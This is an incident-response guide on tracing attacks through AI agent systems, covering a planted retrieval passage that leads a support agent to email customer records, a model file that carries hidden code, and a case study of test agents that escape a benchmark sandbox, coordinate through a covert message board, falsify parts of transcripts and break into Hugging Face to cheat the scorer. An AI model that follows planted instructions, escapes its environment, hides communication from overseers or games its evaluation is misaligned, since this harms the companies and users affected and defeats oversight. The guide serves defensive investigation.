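5. The tester changes one entry in the inference server's log and removes another. The colleague has to find both changes using the separate copy.
6. The colleague picks a live request from near the end of the retention period and checks that its full input, passages and model hash are still available. A setting that deletes logs early may otherwise go unnoticed until a real investigation.

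## Tracing an incident backwards and forwards across the layers

In *lateral tracing*, an investigator follows the evidence of an incident from one layer into the others, back to its sources and forward to its effects. This differs from *lateral movement*, in which an attacker uses access to one machine or account to get into another.

A security team that looks only for lateral movement can miss an attack on an AI system. In the kettle incident, the agent used its own account throughout, and nobody logged in anywhere they shouldn't have. Software that monitors for unusual logins would have found nothing, but an investigator could still trace the email back to the ticket.

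### The procedure

1. Fix the harmful action. Choose one event, such as a single email, and get its time, account and recipient from the system that carried it out. An attacker who controls the agent may not control the email service, so the email service's log is better evidence than the agent's.
2. Recover the run behind it by finding the trace that contains the matching tool call. If no trace matches, look for a missing record and find out who else could have used the service account's credential.
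3. List everything in the model's input when it produced the call: the system prompt, the retrieved passages, the customer's message, earlier tool results and anything from the agent's memory. Also run the recorded messages through the chat template from the loaded model file and read the result. The inference server applies the template after the agent's program has sent the messages, so the agent's log would not show an instruction that an altered template added.
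4. Pick out the suspect items. Search each one for the values in the harmful call, such as the outside email address, then test what the model does without it.
5. Follow each suspect item to its writer. Use the identity that the storage system verified, not the name on the item.
6. Cross into the layer that the writer belongs to and treat the write as the new harmful action. Find the process that made it and what that process had read or loaded. Repeat until the next answer would no longer lead to a useful repair.
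7. Go forward from every compromised point found along the way, and look for other effects.

The search in step 4 resembles AuthGraph, a defence designed to block harmful calls while an agent is running (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*). In the paper's example, a hotel listing contains a planted flight code, and the agent tries to book that flight. The rules allow only codes that came from the flight search, so the checker looks for the code in that search's raw results, doesn't find it and blocks the booking. On the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, AuthGraph cut the attack success rate from 40% to 1%, and the agent still completed 76% of its tasks. An investigator can run the same kind of search after an incident. The search will miss a value that the attacker disguised or split into pieces, so finding no match doesn't rule an item out.

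Step 5 matters because labels can be wrong. In one of the staged attacks in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, an agent sent an email without asking the user to confirm it. In an earlier session, a second agent with a malicious system prompt had sent the instruction to skip confirmation, and the first agent had saved it to memory, where it was listed as the user's preference.

### A trace that leads to the model file

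Suppose the retailer keeps the records that a trace needs. On a Friday, it learns that a stranger has a list of its customers. This is a new, invented incident with illustrative figures.

The email service's log shows that the support agent's account sent 250 customer records to an outside address at 2:10 p.m. on Thursday. The matching trace begins with a customer's question about a toaster warranty. The search returned ten passages, one of which contains an instruction to email customer records. The outside address appears in that passage and nowhere else in the model's input.

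The passage lists its source as ticket 48213, but the ticket system has no ticket with that number and no record of deleting one. An investigator who assumed staff had deleted the ticket would look for a customer who doesn't exist. The store's log shows that the passage was written at 9:04 a.m. on Thursday with the inference host's credential instead of the nightly job's.

The trace now moves to the inference layer. The host restarted on Monday, three days before the email, and loaded a model file whose hash isn't on the retailer's list of checked files. An engineer had switched to a newer version from the hub without a review. The process log shows that loading this file also started a second program, which was still running on Thursday. The connection log shows that the host contacted the store at 9:04, but not which program made the connection.

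The unverified file is so far only one possible cause. The host had also received a software update on Tuesday, and an engineer had logged in on Wednesday to fix a disk. The investigator therefore loads a copy of the file on an isolated machine with a dummy credential and a dummy store. The same second program starts, finds the credential and writes a passage. The investigator then repeats the update and the engineer's commands on another clean machine, and neither has any of these effects.

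Each stage of this trace could look like the end of the investigation, because each one suggests a repair.

| Where the investigator stops | What staff would fix | What stays compromised |
|---|---|---|
| The passage | They delete it | Any other planted passages, the credential, the host and the model file |
| The credential | They also replace it | The host, where the attacker's program can pick up the new one, read prompts and change answers |
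| The host | They also rebuild it | The model file, which runs the same program when the new host loads it |
| The model file | They also replace it | Other machines that loaded it, and anything the attacker has already taken or changed |

If the retailer only deleted the passage, the program on the host could write another one the next morning with different wording.

### Going forward from each compromised point

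The investigator first searches the retrieval logs for the planted passage and finds that it reached the model in 23 requests. Seven of those requests led to emails containing customer records, and the retailer had known about only one of these emails.

The investigator next checks what else the host's credential has written since Monday and finds two more planted passages. One never appeared in search results. The other led the support agent to edit a wiki page on supplier payments, and the finance agent read the edited version in four runs. Tracing forward only from the passage found first would have missed this. Each of those four runs now needs its own trace, because the finance agent can access invoices.

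The host handled about 8,000 requests between Monday's restart and Friday morning. The attacker's program could have read all of them, including any customer records in the tool results. The host's outgoing connections may show whether the program sent that text anywhere. A search for the file's hash also finds a test server that loaded the same file on Tuesday.

The blast-radius map shows ten nodes within reach of the inference host, and the forward trace shows effects at six of them: the store, the support agent, the database, email, the wiki and the finance agent. For the other four (refunds, the HR agent, invoices and payroll), the investigator should record whether complete logs show no misuse or the logs have gaps.

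### Finding the passage responsible

The planted passage in the toaster incident was easy to spot because it contained the attacker's address. A false refund period would give no such clue, so researchers have developed other ways to find the text that led to an output. *TracLLM* (2025) calls this task *context traceback* and lists investigating attacks among its uses.

The simplest method is a *removal test*. The investigator removes one passage, runs the model again and checks whether the output changes. Like any counterfactual test, this can mislead when two passages have the same effect. Suppose the attacker had planted two passages with the same instruction, and the model made the harmful call at these rates:

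- in 40 of 100 runs with both passages
- in 33 of 100 with only the first
- in 31 of 100 with only the second
- in none without either

Removing the first passage lowers the count by only 9, and removing the second lowers it by only 7, so each looks unimportant. A *Shapley value* corrects this by averaging an item's contribution over the combinations of other items. The first passage adds 33 on its own and 9 when the second is already there, for an average of 21. The second adds 31 on its own and 7 when the first is already there, for an average of 19. The two values add up to the full 40.

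However, this approach takes a lot of computation, because ten passages have 1,024 possible combinations and each needs many runs. *TracLLM* reports that existing methods of this kind require heavy computation on long inputs, perform poorly, or both.

An *attribution score* is an estimate of how much a text contributed to the output. *AttnTrace* (2025) calculates these scores from the model's attention weights, the numbers that control how much the model draws on each part of its input. The retailer could use this method because it has the model's weights. A high score doesn't prove that the output would have been different without the text, so the investigator should use the scores to decide which texts to remove first.

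Other methods are designed for retrieval stores. The system in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) starts with a question that got a wrong answer, retrieves likely passages and identifies the poisoned ones, repeating this until none remain among the top results. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) narrows the store to a set of candidates, scores each one's responsibility and uses an adjustable threshold to separate poisoned texts from harmless ones. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) records each run in full. After an alarm, it returns to the passages the model used and ranks suspicious stretches of text within them, partly by replaying the run. This is useful when a wiki page is genuine except for one line.

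The retailer would need both approaches. The recorded run is the better place to look for the cause of Thursday's email, because the store may have changed since then. Repeated searches of the current store are better for finding poisoned passages that haven't caused harm yet. Neither approach identifies who wrote the passage, so the investigator still has to trace it to the host's credential.

### Finding the step responsible

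When an agent takes dozens of steps, or several agents work together, the investigator also has to find where the run went wrong. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) proposed automating it and introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success, and chooses the earliest if a run has several. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs.

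| Test | Runs | Best accuracy, agent | Best accuracy, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, April 2026 | 220 failures with full records | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Short runs from Who&When, 9 steps on average | 66.7% | 52.4% |
| Zheng and colleagues, October 2026 | Long runs from Who&When, 29 steps on average | 82.1% | 39.3% |

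The tests used different runs and models, so the table can't show how much of the improvement came from better methods. Some of it may have come from better records. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, found that one method identified the right step 30% of the time with full records, but only 17% without the agents' inputs and the description of the system. They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures, because those logs contain only the agents' outputs. Letting the method rerun parts of the system raised average step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%.

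Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report the newest figures in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, for which they prompted recent models directly. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best step accuracy on long runs. All the scores for long runs are whole numbers out of 28, which suggests a test set of 28 runs. If so, Opus 4.8 led the next two models by only one run. An investigator who accepted the model's answer would still choose the wrong step more often than the right one. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found step accuracy markedly lower than agent accuracy for every method it compared.

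A model's answer may leave out information that the model contains. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of small open-weight models. With one model, prompting identified the right step in at most 14% of short runs, compared with 48% for the classifier. The retailer could try this with an open-weight model, but it would first need failures with labelled steps.

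Some of the low accuracy may also come from asking for only one step. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026), three experts independently marked every step that contributed to each of 289 failures. All three agreed on only 16.2% of the steps that anyone marked, and 56.1% were marked by just one expert. The researchers recommend asking several different models, more than once each, and ranking the steps by how many answers include them. This gives an investigator a list of places to check, which is more useful than one confident answer.

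These datasets mostly contain accidental errors on research and coding tasks. The accuracy measured on them may not apply to attacks, where someone may have tried to hide the decisive step. The datasets also cover only what happened within a run, so none of the methods could have traced the toaster question back to the model file.

An agent often goes wrong before the step that does the damage. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a support agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. Blaming the refund call would miss the decision before it. Shah's method reruns the agent many times from each step to find the last point at which a fresh decision could still change the outcome. Suppose the retailer's agent sends the harmful email in 34 of 100 reruns from the start, but in all 100 reruns that begin after the database query. In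 that case, the agent was already committed to sending the email by the time it made the query.

The size of the effect alone can't locate that point, because rerunning the agent from an early, irrelevant step also repeats every later decision and makes the early step appear to matter. Shah tested the method on simulated runs with known causes, where it found the right step, but evidence from real incidents would be stronger.

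### Repeated runs with and without one item

Replaying the same input can produce different outputs even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove random choice. According to Shah, this happens with hosted models because the arithmetic depends on how the server groups requests. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed can repeat its output exactly, but the replay shows only what happens with that seed.

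The rest of the system can vary too. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code of 71 failed agent runs in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, without calling a model. With the original settings, 42 replays matched the original runs in printed output, database changes and test results. When they reset the random-number generator before every interaction, 68 matched. Most of the mismatches under the original settings were only differences in text about when login tokens expired, but in four cases the database contents differed even though the output and test results matched. The retailer should therefore compare the actions and stored data in a replay as well as the text.

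An agent may also succeed on a second attempt without any correction. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) asked 13 models to diagnose 62 failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office. Each model chose one step and a replacement action, and the original agent continued from there five times. As a control, the study also repeated the agent's original action and let the agent continue five times. With a randomly chosen step and the original action, the agent still succeeded 27.7% of the time. On another dataset the paper cites, unguided reruns repaired only 6.9% of failures. Because this rate can differ so much between systems, an investigator needs a control from the same system.

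The best model's corrections raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the control, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. In one run, several models replaced the same email, and the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five in the control. If the correction had no effect, a gap that wide would still occur about one time in 20, so five runs of each kind are barely enough to distinguish even a large difference from chance.

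A correction can also work without fixing the source of the problem. Canale and Soulis point out that their score rewards an effective intervention, which may come later than the earliest cause. At the retailer, changing the recipient at the last step would stop the leak but leave the planted passage in the store. *CausalFlow* (2026) looks for small repairs by changing single steps and rerunning what follows, and it has the same limitation for an investigator.

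In the toaster incident, the investigator wants to know whether the planted passage led to the harmful call. They rerun the recorded input 100 times on an isolated copy of the system, with tools that return the recorded results and send nothing. They then run it another 100 times with the planted passage replaced by a harmless one of similar length, so that a shorter input can't explain any difference. They repeat both tests with the unverified model file.

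| Model file | Harmful calls with the planted passage | Harmful calls with a harmless passage |
|---|---|---|
| A clean copy made from the developer's weights | 34 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| The unverified file, on an isolated machine | 37 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

With the clean copy, the passage raised the rate by 34 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 25 to 44). A single replay would have missed the effect 66% of the time. Five replays would all have missed it 13% of the time (0.66⁵), and the investigator might then have cleared the passage.

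If the agent had also made the harmful call in 10 of 100 runs with the harmless passage, the planted passage would account for only about 24 of every 34 harmful calls. The investigator would then have to look for another cause in the input, such as a second planted passage.

The two model files gave similar results, so the unverified file's weights and template probably did not cause the call. If the unverified file had produced harmful calls without the passage, the investigator would suspect a backdoor. The test used an isolated copy, which may behave differently from the live server, so it cannot rule out that the attacker's program changed the answer there on Thursday.

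### Common errors in a trace

It is a mistake to ask the agent why it sent the email and treat the answer as evidence, because the agent generates new text from whatever is in its input, which may include the planted passage and a cover story. In the toaster incident, the answer would also pass through a server that the attacker controls. The agent's recorded reasoning from Thursday is more useful, but it may be incomplete. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour.

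Using a second model to read the trace doesn't solve this problem. Wang and colleagues warn that a model reading planted text can attribute an action to the wrong source, so AuthGraph searches the raw tool results for a value instead of relying on a model's summary. An investigator can use a model to suggest where to look, then check each suggestion against the records.

Investigators can also easily mistake time order for cause. The Monday restart, the Tuesday update and the Wednesday login all came before the planted passage, and a timeline that listed only the restart or only the login would look convincing. The investigator should write down every event that could have given a program access to the credential, then look for a test whose result would depend on which event did.

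Another error is to treat missing logs as proof that nothing happened. If the inference host sent no process records from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. on Wednesday, the host may have been idle, the logging program may have crashed, or the attacker may have stopped the logging program. Liu and Lu recorded "match", "difference" and "unknown" separately. When a replay ran out of resources before they could check its final state, they counted that state as unknown. The retailer should likewise mark the three missing hours as unknown and look for records elsewhere, such as the store's log of writes by the host's credential.

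### Grading each link

A finished trace can look equally certain at every point, even when one link comes from a log and the next from a guess. The investigator should therefore give each link one of three grades:

- *Observed*: a record from a system that the attacker did not control shows the link directly.
- *Inferred*: records show both ends, and a test or argument connects them.
- *Assumed*: no evidence shows the link, but the account needs it.

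| Link in the toaster incident | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| The support agent's account emailed 250 records to an outside address | The email service's log | Observed |
| The search returned the planted passage | The retrieval store's log | Observed |
| The passage led the model to make the harmful call | Repeated runs with and without it | Inferred |
| The host's credential wrote the passage | The store's log of verified writers | Observed |
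| The program that came with the model file used the credential | The same behaviour on an isolated machine | Inferred |
| The owner of the hub account put the program in the file | None, since someone may have stolen the account | Assumed |

A link can gain or lose a grade as new evidence arrives. If the host had recorded which program contacted the store at 9:04, and had sent that record to a separate system before the attacker could alter it, the fifth link would be graded as observed. If the investigator learned that the attacker had an administrator's login for the store, the store's log would no longer count as independent evidence, and both links that rely on it would need support from another source.

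The investigator should note beside each inferred or assumed link what evidence would settle it and whether the answer would change a repair. The retailer has to replace the model file whoever put the program in it, so it can leave the last link unresolved. The fifth link deserves more work because, if the credential leaked through the engineer's login instead, replacing the file would leave the attacker with another way in.

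## Applying the methods to the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the company behind the best-known model hub. Both companies have published long accounts, and outside researchers have examined parts of the evidence. This makes the intrusion one of the few real chains where a reader can test the contributing conditions and judge how well the evidence supports each link.

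### From a test environment to Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do without them. On 8 July, agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet. OpenAI attributes most of what followed to an internal research model that it never intended to release, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol.

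The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages in the internal service that supplied their software packages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face tokens in a public dataset, belonging to users who could upload files, and posted them on the board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset that exploited a flaw in Hugging Face's *workers*, the programs that process uploaded datasets, and a worker returned secrets from its environment. That afternoon, agents used a second flaw to run commands on a worker. They used the credentials they collected to move on to other machines, the company's internal network and its source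 code. According to OpenAI, they went from running code on one worker to administrator-level access in under 13 hours.

The last recorded action was on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off the agents' network access. The source is *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's report by the technology company noze.

### What the agents reached

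OpenAI's technical report confirms that the agents:

- ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers
- gained root access (full control) on at least one *node*, a machine that runs such workers
- obtained administrator-equivalent access to one Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines that one system manages together
- downloaded four private code repositories

The agents also accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face's summary, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), links all five to ExploitGym or the related benchmark CyberGym. The only customer records the agents read were operational data about searches.

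The blast radius was larger than these confirmed effects. For example, one stolen credential let the agents list about 54 Kubernetes destinations. The accounts differ on how many clusters the agents controlled. noze says the credential gave administrator rights over several, while OpenAI's summary lists one, plus a privileged program that the agents started in another. noze may be describing what the credential allowed, and OpenAI what the agents demonstrably did with it. A defender deciding which machines to inspect should use the larger figure.

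Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into the systems of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and into an account at another, unnamed service, and used both as staging points.

### Testing the contributing conditions

The alternatives in this counterfactual test are illustrative, and so are the judgements about what would have followed.

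| Condition | Realistic alternative | What would probably have followed | Contributing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working user tokens were in a public dataset | Hugging Face finds and revokes exposed tokens | The agents need another account that can upload | Probably |
| Workers followed instructions inside uploaded datasets | Workers treat every upload purely as data | The malicious dataset has no effect | Yes |
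| Workers could reach powerful secrets | Each worker gets a short-lived key for one dataset | The agents control some workers but struggle to get further | Yes |
| Nobody combined Hugging Face's security alerts in time | An urgent alert reaches a responder on 11 July | The intrusion ends sooner | Yes |
| OpenAI's test workloads shared a package-service credential | Each workload has its own limited credential | The July route stays open | Not directly |
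| OpenAI's evaluations continued after the alerts of 27 June and 5 July | They stay off until staff understand how the agents were communicating | The runs that attacked Hugging Face do not start | Yes |
| The benchmark included tasks that no model had ever solved | OpenAI removes those tasks | Fewer agents look for a way to cheat | Probably |

The exposed tokens were interchangeable, so they have to be tested as a group. Revoking all the tokens would have delayed the agents, but they might have found another way to upload. The public can open accounts on Hugging Face, and Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* describes agents trying to build tools to get through the sign-up checks.

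Stolen secrets let the agents go from compromising a worker to compromising the company. According to noze, workers could get temporary keys from the cloud's metadata service, and Hugging Face blocked that access only after the incident. The most damaging credential belonged to a connector that was shared between clusters and had administrator rights because of a setup error. If the connector had been given only its intended rights, stealing its credential would have gained the agents much less.

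The shared package-service credential is the hardest condition to judge. In May, agents used it to build an earlier message board. In June, they combined it with a software flaw to become administrators of the package service. But OpenAI removed the credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July, before the intrusion began. Within three days, agents had built another board in the same service, and Wijk and colleagues say this required only the permissions needed to install packages. The credential therefore wasn't necessary for the July attack.

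The shared credential may still have contributed indirectly. Without it, there might have been no earlier board. OpenAI trained the model used by the agents that built the July board while the earlier board existed, and it thinks that training probably made the idea of building a board more obvious to them. Testing this would require retraining the model under different conditions, which is far more work than rerunning a recorded input.

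Whether a different response to the alerts would have prevented the intrusion depends on which response the investigator considers. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that someone had administrator-level control of the package service. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. Stopping only the June run would probably not have protected Hugging Face, because later runs carried out the attack. Pausing all such evaluations until someone had explained the message board would have prevented those runs.

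OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time how significant the board was. It also accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The unsolved tasks gave agents a reason to look for another way to pass. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. Removing them would have made an attack less likely, though some agents might still have cheated on difficult but solvable tasks.

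The missing safeguards are a less straightforward candidate. OpenAI reports preliminary tests in which its production software and system prompt together reduced the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. But the evaluation was meant to measure the models without the filters that block dangerous cyber work, so leaving those filters on was not a realistic alternative. Instructing the models to stay within the test environment was realistic, but the published figure doesn't show how much that would have helped, because OpenAI tested the instruction together with other changes.

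### What Hugging Face could say on 16 July

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave the first public account three days after the intrusion ended. Later reports supplied most of the missing details.

| Question | First disclosure, 16 July | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Who did it? | An autonomous agent system running an unknown model | OpenAI's agents, mainly running an internal research model |
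| How did they get in? | Through two flaws in dataset processing | The same two flaws, with exposed user tokens as an earlier step |
| How far did they get? | Into several internal clusters | Code on 41 workers, root on at least one node, four private repositories downloaded |
| Did they take customer data? | Still under investigation | They accessed five datasets and data about searches |
| Did they alter public models or datasets? | No evidence of it | Still no evidence of it |

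The first disclosure has held up well because Hugging Face separated what it had verified from what it was still checking. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted on 20 July that the company had not publicly named an attacker or a type of model. Anyone guessing then would probably have blamed a criminal or a foreign government.

Hugging Face said it had verified that its software supply chain was clean, meaning its published packages and container images (ready-to-run copies of software). That was correct, but a reader in July could have wrongly concluded that the agents never reached the source code. OpenAI later reported that the agents had changed a private source repository, proposed a code change and triggered an automated workflow. Nobody merged or released the change, so the published software was unaffected.

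OpenAI did not know at first it was involved. On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer and asked whether the intrusion had affected its data. Two days later, a monitoring alert about OpenAI's own cloud systems led it to investigate an ExploitGym run. The activity behind that alert was not part of the attack on Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an outside account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same outside account and the network name of OpenAI's package service. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

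No trace identifier connects one company's logs to another's, so the stolen credentials served as the link. This worked only because both companies had recorded exactly which credentials the agents used.

### Rebuilding 17,600 actions

While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from a code-running sandbox at a third company, which the agents had used as a base. Its investigators matched the commands in those logs to Hugging Face's own records from the workers and other systems. They recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and grouped related actions into about 6,280 clusters. Hugging Face's animated replay, *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, gives the exact total as 17,613. noze's daily figures add up to the same number, with 7,677 actions (44%) on 11 July.

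The logs were too long for people to read line by line, so Hugging Face turned to language models. It first tried commercial models hosted by other companies, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

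Hugging Face's full technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), describes the investigation with that model. Much of the work was decoding, because the agents had compressed and encrypted the material they moved. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators found after decoding. If Hugging Face had replaced only the keys that search found, most of the stolen ones would have kept working.

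The investigators did not find every copy of the evidence. In September, Swarm traces decoded more than 80,000 pieces of attack material from links that the agents had left on a public link-shortening service. Hugging Face knew that the agents had used such services but did not know about this set of links, which had been public for over two months. The company said it already had the same material and had revoked the keys in July.

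### Observed and inferred links

The grades for a finished trace can be applied to the main findings.

| Link or finding | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Workers ran the agents' commands | Hugging Face's platform logs, which match the sandbox logs | Observed |
| The agents did not alter published container images | The images still match their expected hashes | Observed |
| The intruders were OpenAI's agents | Both companies found the same credentials and outside account | Inferred on 20 July; observed once OpenAI had examined the agents' records |
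| The agents wanted to cheat on the test | Their recorded reasoning and the files they chose | Inferred |
| Training made the agents more likely to build a message board | OpenAI's later review of training runs | Inferred |

The match with platform logs matters because the agents had root access to the sandbox and could have changed its logs. An action logged only in the sandbox is less well supported than one that Hugging Face's own systems also recorded.

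OpenAI's records need a similar check. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts at falsification it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator would still want a second source for any step that depends on a single transcript.

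Investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, but calls this an inference. Wijk and colleagues read the agents' messages and reasoning and concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many agents already had a way to produce the required answers but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Both motives amount to cheating, but they suggest different repairs. Removing the solutions from Hugging Face would not have satisfied an agent that wanted information about the scorer.

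The accounts are also not fully independent of one another. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI without payment, though they accepted free use of its models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

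Outsiders have confirmed parts of the story from public material. *Swarm traces* decoded the links, and *Dead drops in public*, a security vendor's article in SC Media, lists 544 files and other objects that the agents left in two public repositories. These objects cover less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108. This evidence supports the companies' description of the attack's busiest phase, but it can't confirm what happened inside OpenAI in June.

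### A second chain, and the missing four-layer case

Another chain crossed company boundaries when Anthropic's test agent published a malicious package and then got into a security vendor's infrastructure. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) reports that the package ran on 15 systems, which is not a count of the organisations the agent broke into. Anthropic had misconfigured the evaluations, and the agent could not have published the package without internet access. The outside systems also contributed by running a stranger's package where it could reach credentials.

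Neither case involved a poisoned model file or a poisoned retrieval store. Hugging Face stores millions of models, but the agents got in through its dataset workers. Those workers most resemble the retailer's nightly job, since both automatically process material that anyone can submit. Agents read text on the message board and acted on it, as they might with text from a retrieval store, but they looked for it themselves, whereas a retrieval program adds passages to a model's input automatically. The intrusion is therefore good evidence about exposed credentials and excessive permissions, but almost none about how often a planted passage would fool a support agent.

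No public post-mortem appears to describe an incident that joins all four layers. The NemoClaw demonstration came close. It involved a model server, an altered chat template and an agent, but no retrieval store, and researchers ran it on their own system. Microsoft investigated a break-in at a document-retrieval platform in which the attackers collected keys and did not need to plant text for an agent.

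Attackers have little reason to use all four layers when a shorter route works. An attack that used all four could also have happened and gone undocumented, because an agent's logs alone would not let investigators trace it back to the model file. The retailer's route B, from a malicious model file to an email containing customer records, is still hypothetical, although attackers or researchers have carried out each kind of step separately.

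## Containing the incident and rebuilding in the right order

When the retailer learns of the toaster incident on Friday, it has to act before the trace reaches the malicious model file. Microsoft advises responders to stop ongoing harm first and investigate at the same time. It also says they should be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, before anyone knows the cause.

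The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) tells responders to make forensic copies before containment. This conflicts with Microsoft's advice only when a containment action destroys evidence. For example, restarting a server erases its memory, but switching off an email tool leaves the evidence intact.

### The order of action

1. Stop the harmful tool actions. Block the support agent's database queries, emails, refunds and wiki edits in the systems that carry them out, because a compromised inference server can ignore a new line in the system prompt. Have staff answer customers, and hold the finance agent's payments until a person approves them. This comes first because nobody can recall an emailed record, and because it works whatever the cause turns out to be.
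2. Copy the evidence that will disappear soonest. Brezinski and Killalea (2002), in *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving*, advise collecting the most volatile evidence first, so memory and the list of running programs come before the disk. Copy the inference host's memory even if nobody suspects the host yet. Save the retrieval store and the loaded model file as well.
3. Revoke the host's credential and every other secret the host could read, including temporary keys. This comes before isolation because an attacker who has copied a key can use it from another machine. Keep the replacements off the host until staff have rebuilt it.
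4. Isolate the inference host and the test server that loaded the same file. Cut their network connections but leave them running. Without any credential, the attacker's program could still read prompts and change answers.
5. Stop all writes to the retrieval store and pause the nightly job. The job would otherwise copy the altered wiki page that night. This step can wait until now because a planted passage can do little while the agent has no tools.
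6. Rebuild each part from verified sources.

Moving customers to staff in the first step also makes the second step safer. The host handled about 8,000 requests in four days, or about 14 every ten minutes. If the assistant stayed online during a ten-minute copy of the host's memory, the attacker's program could read about 14 more requests.

Meghnagi and colleagues point out that shutting down a customer-facing assistant may be the safest choice but also costly. They recommend preparing graduated measures, such as a way to revoke an agent's access to one connector in minutes without redeploying the application. The retailer needs a full shutdown on Friday because it can't yet rule out the server. In the kettle incident, blocking the email tool would have stopped the leak.

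### When to change the order

When time is short, staff may have to contain the incident before they copy evidence. If the nightly job starts in 20 minutes, they should pause it before they copy anything. If the host is sending out customer data, they should cut its outgoing connections before copying its memory. They lose the live connections as evidence, but most of the memory survives because the machine is still on.

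Revoking a credential can destroy evidence if the attacker's program deletes itself when the credential stops working. Whether to wait depends on what the credential can do in the meantime. If it can only write to a store that no working agent reads, staff can take ten minutes to copy the memory first. If it can read customer records, they should revoke it at once, even if that destroys the evidence.

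Revoking a credential can also stop a vital service. Suppose the retailer's checkout uses the same credential to fetch prices. Staff should remove the credential's permission to write to the store, give the checkout its own key, confirm that customers can pay, and then revoke the old credential.

Some teams put off containment so they can watch the attacker. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) warns that the attacker may use that time to gain more access or compromise other systems, and advises teams to consult their legal department before delaying containment. At the retailer, the saved memory and logs should provide much of the same evidence with less risk.

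The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends reversible containment. Staff can restore a wrongly blocked permission in seconds, but they can't recover the memory of a host they have wiped. NIST also suggests considering how long each measure should last, such as a few hours or two weeks. Without an end date, an emergency block can stay in place long after staff have forgotten the reason for it.

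### How the attack comes back

| What staff clean | What they leave | How the attack returns |
|---|---|---|
| The model file and the host | Three planted passages in the store | A customer's question brings one up |
| The store | The program on the host, with a working credential | The program writes a new passage |
| The model file, the host and the store | The wiki page that the support agent edited | The nightly job copies it into the clean store, and the finance agent reads it directly |
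| All of these and the wiki | The test server that loaded the same file | The program there writes to the store, if that server has a credential that allows it |

A clean model file doesn't fix the problem in the first row, because the clean copy also followed the planted passage in the investigator's reruns.

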